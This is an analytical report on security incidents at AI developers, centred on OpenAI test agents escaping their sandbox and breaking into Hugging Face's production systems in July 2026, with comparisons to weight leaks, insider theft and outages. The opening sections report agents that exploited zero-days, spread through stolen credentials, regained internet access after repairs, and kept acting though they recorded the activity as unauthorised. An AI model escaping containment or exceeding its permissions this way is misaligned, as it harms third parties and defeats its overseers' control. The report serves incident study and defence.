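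Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including two days of preparation elsewhere, according to the summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 44 per cent of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

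### The weakness behind each step

The two companies' accounts give roughly this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base | The program was open to anyone without a sign-in, and had an exploitable weakness |
| 10 July | Found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users | The credentials were in a public dataset |
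| 11 July | Read secrets from a production server, then ran commands on it | Flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets |
| 11–12 July | Spread to more servers and clusters | Keys within reach of a compromised server, and a shared account with far too many permissions |
| 12–13 July | Entered the internal network and copied private code | Keys taken in the previous steps |

The shared account fits particularly well with the view that configuration comes first. Someone had mistakenly given it full administrator rights when setting it up, so one stolen credential gave access to several internal clusters. The IT company noze concludes that "the chain broke on identities, not on code".

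That describes how the agents spread, but not how they got in. They entered through two flaws that exposed the server's secrets and let them run commands. OpenAI calls both flaws zero-days, so prompt patching could not have kept the agents out. The intrusion therefore offers evidence both for starting with exploitable flaws and stolen credentials, because of how the agents got in, and for starting with configuration, because of everything that followed.

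Two security commentaries treat the incident as ordinary. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* points out that none of the techniques would have looked unusual in a security test report from 2015. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames common failures of design and operations at OpenAI. Both are right that the kinds of weakness were familiar, but a flaw of a familiar kind can still be unknown in a particular program, so the intrusion was not necessarily easy to prevent.

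One comparison within the case is better evidence that permissions mattered. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the dataset exploit on a different production server and obtained that server's temporary credentials. The agent could use these credentials to read information about its own server, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. An agent running on the research model, starting from another compromised server, found a credential for the shared account and could see across a cluster. The software flaw was the same, and much of the difference in access came from the permissions attached to the credentials. The two models may also have differed in skill, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permissions.

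### What they reached and what they left alone

OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face says the agents opened no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. It found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or software packages.

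The accounts differ slightly on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its repositories. OpenAI says the agents modified a repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automated job, before the proposal was closed and its branch was deleted. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against reading too much into such findings, because an intruder may have been able to tamper with a company's packages even if the company shipped no altered ones.

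Neither company lists secret model weights among the things taken, and the agents were not looking for any. But they forged a valid pass with Hugging Face's own signing material and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Someone trying to steal a private model would want the same kind of access. A two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large as that file, so limits on outgoing data would be much more likely to stop the theft of such a model.

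Events inside OpenAI are arguably more worrying for weights, because the intruders were models that a frontier developer was running itself, and they broke into its own research environment. On 19 July, these agents gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data and does not mention any copying of weights. Thiergart and colleagues had this sort of threat in mind when they counted an AI model as a possible insider.

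### How each company noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting several of them. According to noze's account of the later timeline, the system connected them too late. Several tools had raised alerts, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them during the attack, much of which took place over a weekend.

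About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets from a production server and the last recorded action. That is short compared with Mandiant's cases, where the median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone discovered it. It was still too long, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access in several clusters.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, a team noticed that an agent was communicating with others and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, investigators traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed a shared service and knocked it offline. Engineers discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service only when they investigated the outage.

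An availability problem exposed an intrusion that security alerts had not stopped. This is one reason to use Uptime's broad definition of an incident, and to have the people who investigate outages also look for intruders. An intruder that did not disrupt availability would not have been exposed this way.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI found that the agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced. This match is good evidence that the two companies were investigating the same event, but it doesn't independently confirm the rest of their accounts. Wijk and colleagues did not try to check OpenAI's technical report.

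### One event in three sets of records

Researchers who used the methods of Uptime, Verizon and RAND would probably record the intrusion at Hugging Face like this:

| Record | Likely entry | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime's 2024 survey | IT software, since there was no plain "cyberattack" answer | That there was an intruder |
| Uptime's 2025 survey | Cyberattack, unauthorised access and IT software, if it counted among the operator's most common troubles | The order of events |
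| Verizon's breach report | One breach, which began with an exploited vulnerability | The shared account's excessive permissions |
| RAND's list of attack routes | Several routes, including unknown flaws, exposed credentials and misconfiguration | How much each route depended on the others |

OpenAI might answer the same survey differently, reporting the events of 4 July as an outage caused by IT software. Uptime's 2024 list included "outage that resulted in a cyberattack", but in this case the cyberattack came before the outage.

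If an attack has to be intentional, it is also unclear whether this intrusion was one, because no person meant it to happen. Some agents recorded in their reasoning that the activity was unauthorised but continued, while others refused to take part. Hugging Face needed the same defences whether or not the intrusion was intentional.

RAND's classes of attacker also fit this intrusion poorly. The operation lasted days, like those of the amateurs in OC1, but it involved hundreds of agents and several zero-days, which looks more like the work of a state. RAND's experts also scored each route separately, and never gave misconfiguration more than 3 out of 5. At Hugging Face, excessive permissions greatly increased what the agents could reach after they had got in by another route, and separate scores cannot capture this.

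### How far the case generalises

Calling this intrusion a chain of ordinary faults risks circular reasoning. Something must have allowed each successful step, so an investigator looking back over any successful intrusion will find a list of faults. The claim is interesting only if correcting the faults would have changed the outcome. The refusal that stopped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent suggests that correcting them sometimes would.

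A single case also cannot show how often attacks take this form. Verizon provides some broader evidence. It found that stolen credentials play a part in far more breaches than begin with them, which suggests that many intruders combine methods.

Unlike a developer guarding secret weights, Hugging Face is in the business of accepting and processing files from strangers. The agents were also unusual intruders, because they were numerous and noisy and because OpenAI had removed protections that it applies to its public models. Other incidents at AI developers have involved people who already had access, and such people may not need a chain of this sort.

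### Which repair would have stopped it

Cancelling the 14 exposed credentials would probably only have delayed the intrusion. The agents used them to upload datasets, and anyone can sign up for a Hugging Face account.

Fixing the first dataset flaw would not have been enough either. Within 12 hours of using it, the agents had found a second flaw that leaked part of a server's memory and a third that let them run commands. Correcting the shared account would have protected some of the clusters, but the agents could still have copied the code, because they had keys to the internal network and the code repositories before they used that account.

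The most promising single repair at Hugging Face would have been to process uploaded datasets in an isolated environment that held no valuable secrets and had no route to the internal network. The first two flaws would then have exposed nothing important, and the third would only have let the agents run commands on a machine with little on it. This repair depends on design and settings, and does not require anyone to know about the flaws in advance. The isolation could still fail, as it did in OpenAI's test environment, which was also supposed to be sealed off.

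OpenAI could have stopped the whole attack by ending the test, an option that a company attacked by criminals or a foreign state would not have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert in June had not led anyone to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

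Both companies made many repairs at once. Hugging Face closed the dataset flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI removed the shared service from the affected research environment, cut back outgoing connections and put riskier workloads inside virtual machines.

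OpenAI also locked down the weights of the research model and related models. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using them had been shut down. But it took OpenAI until 29 July to find and shut down one more checkpoint, even though this was an emergency and the whole company's attention was on one family of models.

### When one route closes

Closing one route doesn't help much if an intruder can quickly find another, as happened after OpenAI's repairs in early July. On 5 and 6 July its staff rebuilt the compromised service, cancelled credentials and blocked the paths they knew the agents had used. Three attempts to get out on 6 July failed, but early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had internet access again by a different method.

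The clean-up after that also left an opening. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Horatau treats this as a plain failure of incident response, which seems fair. The agents didn't need a new flaw for that step because they had access to files that should have been removed.

Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", as Willison (2026) quotes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Agents can test more paths than people can and replace failed ones faster. Each wrong setting is therefore more dangerous because agents are more likely to find it, and correcting any one setting is less useful because they will go on to try the others.

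To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an intrusion has three stages, each with five possible openings, and each opening has an independent 30 per cent chance of working.

- The chance of getting through one stage is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and through all three it is 58 per cent.
- If the defender closes one opening completely, the overall chance falls only to 53 per cent.
- If the defender instead halves the chance of every opening, it falls to 17 per cent.

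Halving all fifteen openings takes far more work than closing one, but some measures affect many openings at once, such as reducing every account's permissions and keeping secrets off machines that process untrusted files. People who put configuration first recommend both measures, and in this case both would have worked against an intruder with zero-days.

The calculation also assumes that the openings are independent. OpenAI now calls for several independent controls for each security objective, much as RAND's higher levels require independent layers. Horatau criticises the original set-up because the agents had separate containers but could all reach one shared service, so compromising that service undermined several protections at once. A developer counting its layers of defence should count all those that depend on the same program as a single layer.

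## How models and secrets have leaked from AI developers

Most publicly known leaks from AI developers began with someone who already had access or with an employee's mistake, not with a break-in like the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. A developer cannot take back leaked weights, but it can cut off people who only have access to the model, because their requests go to a copy the developer runs. Leaked source code is not enough on its own to run the model, since it is only the human-readable text of a program, such as the tool customers use to reach the model.

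### The two known leaks of weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. In early March, about a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights for download on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly established who posted them, but most likely someone with approved access passed them on. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this had little effect because people were already sharing the weights directly between their computers.

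At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under twenty minutes.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark can help a developer trace a leaked copy.

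Both companies had handed complete copies to outsiders, and neither could recover them. RAND was probably referring to these cases when it counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, "arguably two".

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are poor evidence about closely guarded weights, because Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model fairly freely. Anyone can now legally download far better models than either. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since.

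### Outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview

According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly started using it that same day. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, followed by other outlets, including Fortune (2026).

The group reportedly got in with the credentials of one of its own members, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If so, nobody had to steal a password, and a stricter sign-in check would have done little to stop the group because that member could have passed it.

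Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access to the model. It is less certain how the group used it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats the claim that members used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. That wording doesn't show whether it had noticed anything before journalists contacted it. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own core systems. Nothing public suggests that the group got close to accessing the weights.

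In both the Mistral and Mythos cases, someone at an outside firm had legitimate access and apparently let others share it. Mistral permanently lost control of a set of weights, while Anthropic lost control of an account that it could close. Much of the difference comes from what each company had given the outside firm.

If the group had used Mythos to write a working exploit, it would still have the exploit after its account was closed. People with access can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, covered accusations that three Chinese companies had done this. It concluded that developers increasingly depend on detecting abuse of their services as well as on keeping weights secret. Distillation needs a great many answers, so a few people in a chat group are unlikely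 to produce a rival model this way.

### Anthropic's files and source code

Anthropic made two mistakes shortly before it announced Mythos. The first involved the content management system that stores and publishes its website's pages. Every file that staff uploaded to the system was public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in, as Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*.

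Many of the files were discarded images and logos. Others described an invitation-only retreat for chief executives and the model that Anthropic would later announce as Mythos. Nolan's magazine, Fortune, told Anthropic about the problem, and the company closed off the files that day. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the files did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture.

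The public-by-default setting made this error easy to miss, because a file left public by mistake stays accessible without changing how the web page looks. If the default were private, an employee who forgot to change it would leave a picture missing from the page, and someone would complain.

Five days later, a release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed about 500,000 lines of source code in roughly 1,900 files. Developers usually publish programs in a form that computers can run but people struggle to read. Anthropic appears to have also uploaded the original code to NPM, a site where programmers download software. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) traces the discovery to a post on X. Within about a day, developers had made many copies, so withdrawing the release could not reverse the leak.

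The leak showed competitors how the tool instructs and restrains the model, but it did not include the weights of any Claude model. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought the leak could also help skilled attackers understand Anthropic's internal systems.

Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them. That would be about as worrying, because it would mean that the checks worked as intended and still let the code through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and whatever Anthropic changed then did not prevent a repeat.

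Anthropic called the 2026 leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That description is fair if a breach requires an intruder. Under Verizon's definition, the leak would count as a breach caused by error, because internal data reached people who had no right to it. The leak also resembles the badly handled change that Donnellan considers typical of data centres.

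### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential documents to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets the department lists do not include model weights.

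Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that he took more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. During the same period, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

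Google's monitoring software looked for marks such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from. A member of the company's security team testified that pasting the text into notes had removed those marks. The volume of activity also made detection harder, since the software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day. If it wrongly flagged a hypothetical one event in 100,000, investigators would have 60 false alarms a day.

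In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge in California to make it seem that he was at the office. Google did not notice that his laptop and badge were on different continents. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

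Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour. On 6 January, the day before he was due to fly back to China, FBI agents searched his home.

The legal outcome has changed several times:

- In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.
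- In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government.
- On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to about a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.
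- In October, the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four others. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

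Insider theft has been proven in this case, but state espionage so far has not. Ding fits RAND's OC3 class, which includes insiders acting for themselves.

The damage to Google is also unclear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, and an expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he resigned, so outsiders cannot rule out other copies.

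Stealing weights by Ding's method would be harder. If each of the 14,000 pages took up half a megabyte (another invented figure), they would total 7 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in under a minute. A two-terabyte model is nearly 300 times as large, and nobody can paste it into a notes program. A limit on outgoing data could catch someone copying the model, though it would probably have missed Ding's copying.

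### The cases by cause

At least one developer has suffered an intrusion and not disclosed it publicly. In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, and The New York Times made the intrusion public in July 2024.

| Cause | Developer and date | What got out | Who brought it to light | Could the developer reverse it? |
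|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved recipient probably passed on files | Meta, March 2023 | Weights | 4chan users | No |
| A customer's employee passed on files | Mistral, January 2024 | Weights, compressed | Users of Hugging Face and 4chan | No |
| A contractor's employee reportedly shared access | Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of a model | Bloomberg | It could end the access, but not take back the answers |
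| An employee copied documents | Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | An unnamed outsider | Unclear |
| A wrong setting | Anthropic, March 2026 | Unpublished files | Fortune | It closed access, but outsiders had already read some |
| A packaging mistake | Anthropic, March 2026 (and February 2025) | Source code | A post on X | No |
| An intrusion by an undisclosed method | OpenAI, early 2023 | Internal discussions | The New York Times | No |

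If the two Claude Code leaks count as one, four of the seven cases went through people with legitimate access, two were mistakes and one was an intrusion. Including Microsoft's exposed storage link would bring the mistakes to three, and including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would bring the intrusions to two. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) groups the Hugging Face attack with other escapes from internal testing.

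### Trusted access, third parties and human error

Leaks of files and source code fit the pattern from general data centres fairly well. At Anthropic, a wrong setting exposed files and a badly packaged release exposed source code. No attacker was involved in either leak, and better routine checks could have prevented both. These cases are reasonable evidence for the view that configuration should be the first priority.

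Server configuration and prompt patching matter less for protecting model weights. Meta's and Mistral's files seem to have leaked because someone who was allowed to have them gave them away, which even a perfectly configured and promptly patched server does not prevent. The most relevant measures are handing out fewer full copies and letting outsiders use a model without holding its files, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its contractor.

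Both leaks of weights and the Mythos case also involved third parties, over whom the developer had less control than over its own staff. Many of the third-party breaches in Verizon's data involved flaws in a supplier's software, whereas the incidents at the AI developers came from individuals sharing what they had.

None of these people needed a state's resources, which somewhat weakens the argument for starting with the most capable attackers. RAND's scores for insiders concern people whom an attacker bribes or coerces, but no one has shown that this happened in these cases.

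Several companies also had a warning and dismissed it. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding, Microsoft recorded its scanner's alert as a false alarm, and OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. More alerts would not necessarily have helped, because someone still had to take the existing one seriously, which is difficult when most alerts are false alarms.

### How far seven cases can go

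Only two of the seven cases involved weights, which is too few to rule out much. If trusted people were behind half of all weight leaks, they would be behind both of two randomly chosen leaks 25 per cent of the time. If they were behind only 30 per cent of weight leaks, this would still happen 9 per cent of the time.

The known cases are a biased sample. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files, and a thief who wanted a model for private use would not do that. Suppose that spies had secretly copied weights five times, and that each theft had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none would have become public is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. The lack of any confirmed theft by a state is therefore almost as consistent with several such thefts as with none.

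Secrecy also distorts the column on who brought each case to light. A developer that discovers a leak itself can often deal with it privately, as OpenAI did in 2023, and the case never joins the list. Outsiders revealed all seven listed cases, so the table understates how often developers detect leaks themselves. Anthropic accounts for two of the seven, or three with Mythos, but that may be more because journalists watched it closely in the spring of 2026 than because it was more careless than its rivals.

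Among the incidents that companies notice, insider cases are probably the most undercounted, because an employer can settle them with a warning or a dismissal. Google had already closed Ding's case with a signed statement. His is the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer, and it might never have become public if he had not advertised his work on stage in Beijing.

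## Whether network and power failures put weights at risk

There are no reports of a leak from an AI developer that began with a power cut or a broken network link. Data-centre operators name these failures more often than any others when Uptime asks about outages. But the main danger to weights is that someone copies them, and an outage leaves stored files where they were. Any risk that outages pose to weights comes mostly from what engineers do to restore service.

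### What fails most often

Donnellan and colleagues draw on two Uptime surveys in their outage analysis of May 2026. The 2025 survey mostly covers outages that start in the data centre, while the 2026 survey covers any loss of an IT service, including losses that start with an outside supplier.

| What Uptime asked | Operators who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause of the data centre's latest impactful outage (2025) | 96 | Power 45% |
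| Most common cause of IT service outages over three years (2026) | 403 | Networking 23%, power 21% |
| Most common root causes of major network outages, up to three answers (2026) | 122 | Configuration or change management 41%, malicious cyberattack 9% |
| Most common root causes of major software outages, up to three answers (2026) | 74 | Firmware or software faults 53%, configuration or change management 51%, cyberattack or security issue 15% |

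Several of these rankings are close to ties. Software faults (39 of the 74 operators) lead configuration (38) by one. Networking leads power by about eight operators.

The figure for power is also out of date. In July, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) put it at 56 per cent of 85 operators in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, and they consider the earlier 45 per cent unusually low. With samples this small, chance alone could explain the difference.

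Power is the leading cause of data-centre outages, but it has little to do with secrecy. The most common cause of major power-related outages, named by 39 per cent of 129 operators, is failure of the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that carry the load until generators start. These batteries don't control who can read a file, but network configuration does, because the settings that keep a service reachable also keep strangers out. The 41 per cent in the third row is therefore more relevant to weights than the 45 per cent in the first. However, it still counts operators whose services stopped, and Uptime mostly leaves breaches out of its outage records.

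### What an outage does to the weights

While it lasts, a power or network outage may well hinder someone trying to steal model weights. When a cluster loses power, the working copy of the weights disappears from the chips' memory. Copies on disk survive, but if the developer has encrypted them, nobody can read them without the key. A network failure that cuts off a site also cuts off any intruder, who cannot send two terabytes of weights over a failed link.

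Some network and power failures can put weights at risk. A routing mistake can send traffic through a stranger's equipment, although encryption protects the contents. Some security systems are designed to "fail open", letting everyone through when they break, while others "fail closed" and let nobody through. Engineers often prefer failing open for services that must stay up, but it is a poor choice for anything that guards weights.

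AI training sites may have more outages than other data centres. According to Donnellan and colleagues, some developers built large sites quickly, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and relatively little protection against failure. Training runs already stop and restart whenever components fail. This practice could help security, because staff are less likely to improvise during a restart they perform every week than during one they have never tried.

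### How an empty address record disrupted AWS

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The account below comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that customers use and many other AWS services rely on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. One AWS program regularly draws up a new list of addresses for the database. Three copies of another program, called the Enactor, install these lists independently, so that a single failure won't stop the updates. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in place. On the night of 19 October, this happened in AWS's northern Virginia region:

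1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays while installing a list.
2. A second Enactor installed a much newer list and started a routine clean-up of old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its own.
4. The clean-up deleted that list because it was many versions old.

The deleted list was the one in use, so the database's main address record in the region was left empty. The programs could not repair it, so engineers had to do it by hand. AWS calls this a race condition, a software fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Uptime's list of major outages gives the cause as "Networking system/configuration error", so a survey can put even a well-documented event in a different category from the one the operator's account suggests.

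Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. The rest of the recovery took much longer because other systems had fallen behind. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must use the database to renew a temporary claim on each server. Many claims expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but so slowly that new claims expired before it had finished. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

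New servers then started without working network connections because a backlog delayed their settings. Automatic health checks gave inconsistent results and took working equipment out of service. Engineers switched off part of this automatic response for about four and a half hours.

The outage also affected access controls. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console. As a safeguard, AWS's support site was designed to skip a check of account information if the check failed to respond. During the outage, the check responded with wrong answers, so the site locked out legitimate users.

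AWS does not mention any exposure of customer data. Skipping a broken check is reasonable for a support site, but if a developer's protections for its weights also skipped broken checks, an attacker could get past a check by knocking it offline.

### From outage to exposure

Emergency access is probably the most direct way for a network or power failure to put weights at risk. Companies often keep a "break-glass" account for when normal sign-in fails, and it has to bypass some of the usual checks because those checks may be what has broken. Uptime Institute notes that power problems can disrupt the networks and software that security measures rely on, and AWS's sign-in failures show that a software fault can do the same. The resulting risk to weights is only plausible. An engineer who uses the emergency account to restart a cluster may be able to read every checkpoint in it, and may forget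 to disable the account afterwards.

During an outage at AWS, some customers could not sign in to the console for other regions, even with their root accounts, which have the most access. A developer that found itself locked out like this in an emergency might create a second way to sign in that depended on fewer systems and had weaker protection.

Operators sometimes make hurried changes during outages. AWS switched off automatic responses in 2025. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of the company's status messages, shows that AWS also updated its storage software during an emergency in March 2026 so that the software could work around damaged sites. There is no sign that either change weakened confidentiality, but an engineer could also widen a firewall rule to reach a cluster that has been cut off, and leave it that way. Staff skip steps in calmer conditions too. In the 2026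 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 59 per cent of 199 operators named failure to follow procedures as a common way that human error had contributed to outages.

Monitoring can stop working during an outage. When its Tokyo region had an outage, AWS warned customers that alarms for servers and disks in the affected zone were changing to "Insufficient Data". Those alarms track whether machines are healthy, not who is copying files. But security logs may travel over the same networks, and an intruder could wait for an outage or cause one. Machines that store their logs locally and send them later would fill the gap in the record, but too late to stop a theft.

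An outage can also expose an intruder, as one did at OpenAI on 4 July 2026, but only if engineers investigate why the service failed instead of just restarting it.

Finally, recovering from a failure creates new copies of data. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that AWS advised customers to move everything they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. This was sound advice, and most customers seem to have followed it. Doing the same with model weights would mean hurriedly setting up new copies in unfamiliar places.

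Restoring a system from a backup can also restore old permissions. Suppose a contractor leaves in June and the company removes her access. In September, a fire forces the company to restore its storage system from a May backup that includes the access list, so she is on the list again. Nobody has reported weights leaking this way, but the mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice.

How often any of this happens is unknown. Uptime's 2024 survey included an answer option for outages that led to cyberattacks, but flaws in the list of options make the result hard to use.

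### The fire that destroyed South Korea's G-Drive

Developers can also lose weights altogether. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire as workers removed it from a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96, including G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' working files and had no backup, allegedly because it was too big. Government Technology puts the number of people who lost files at 125,000, while Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, puts it at about 750,000.

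TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites a lawmaker's data showing that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery. These reports can both be true because a backup is a stored copy of the data, while disaster recovery means having other servers ready to take over. A system with only a backup can stay offline for weeks without losing its files.

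Size is a weak reason not to back up weights. The full training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is about twelve terabytes, roughly one-seventieth the size of G-Drive. A developer that lost its newest checkpoint would have to repeat the training done since the previous one. If it lost all its checkpoints, it would have to pay for the whole run again.

Where a backup is kept also matters. DW reports that many customers permanently lost their data in a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg because their backups were in the same building.

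Backups don't help if they are damaged too. In the 2026 survey, 15 per cent of the 74 operators with major software outages named data corruption or synchronisation problems as a common cause. A power cut while a cluster is saving a checkpoint could leave an incomplete file. If training software deletes old checkpoints to free space, a timing fault like the one at AWS could make it delete the only good one. A system that instantly mirrors every change would then delete its copy as well.

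Developers can detect corruption without making another copy of the weights. They calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file when they save it, then calculate it again before loading and compare the two. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint. If the developer stores the original fingerprint where an intruder cannot alter it, the check also catches tampering.

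### Drones over data centres

Armed forces attacked data centres repeatedly in 2026. Iran struck AWS sites with drones during its war with the United States and Israel. AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Water from fire suppression did further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

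AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to keep a region running if one zone fails. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and another in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers moved elsewhere in the weeks between the two failures. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS's explanation that the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

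Ukraine then attacked AI clusters in Russia, where its drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a leading Russian AI developer, between 8 and 11 October. Yandex confirmed a fire and a shutdown at Sasovo (Cyprus Mail, *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub*, 2026) and the loss of several modules at Kaluga (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*). The company had rehearsed losing one of its six sites, but not three in four days (América TeVé, *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*).

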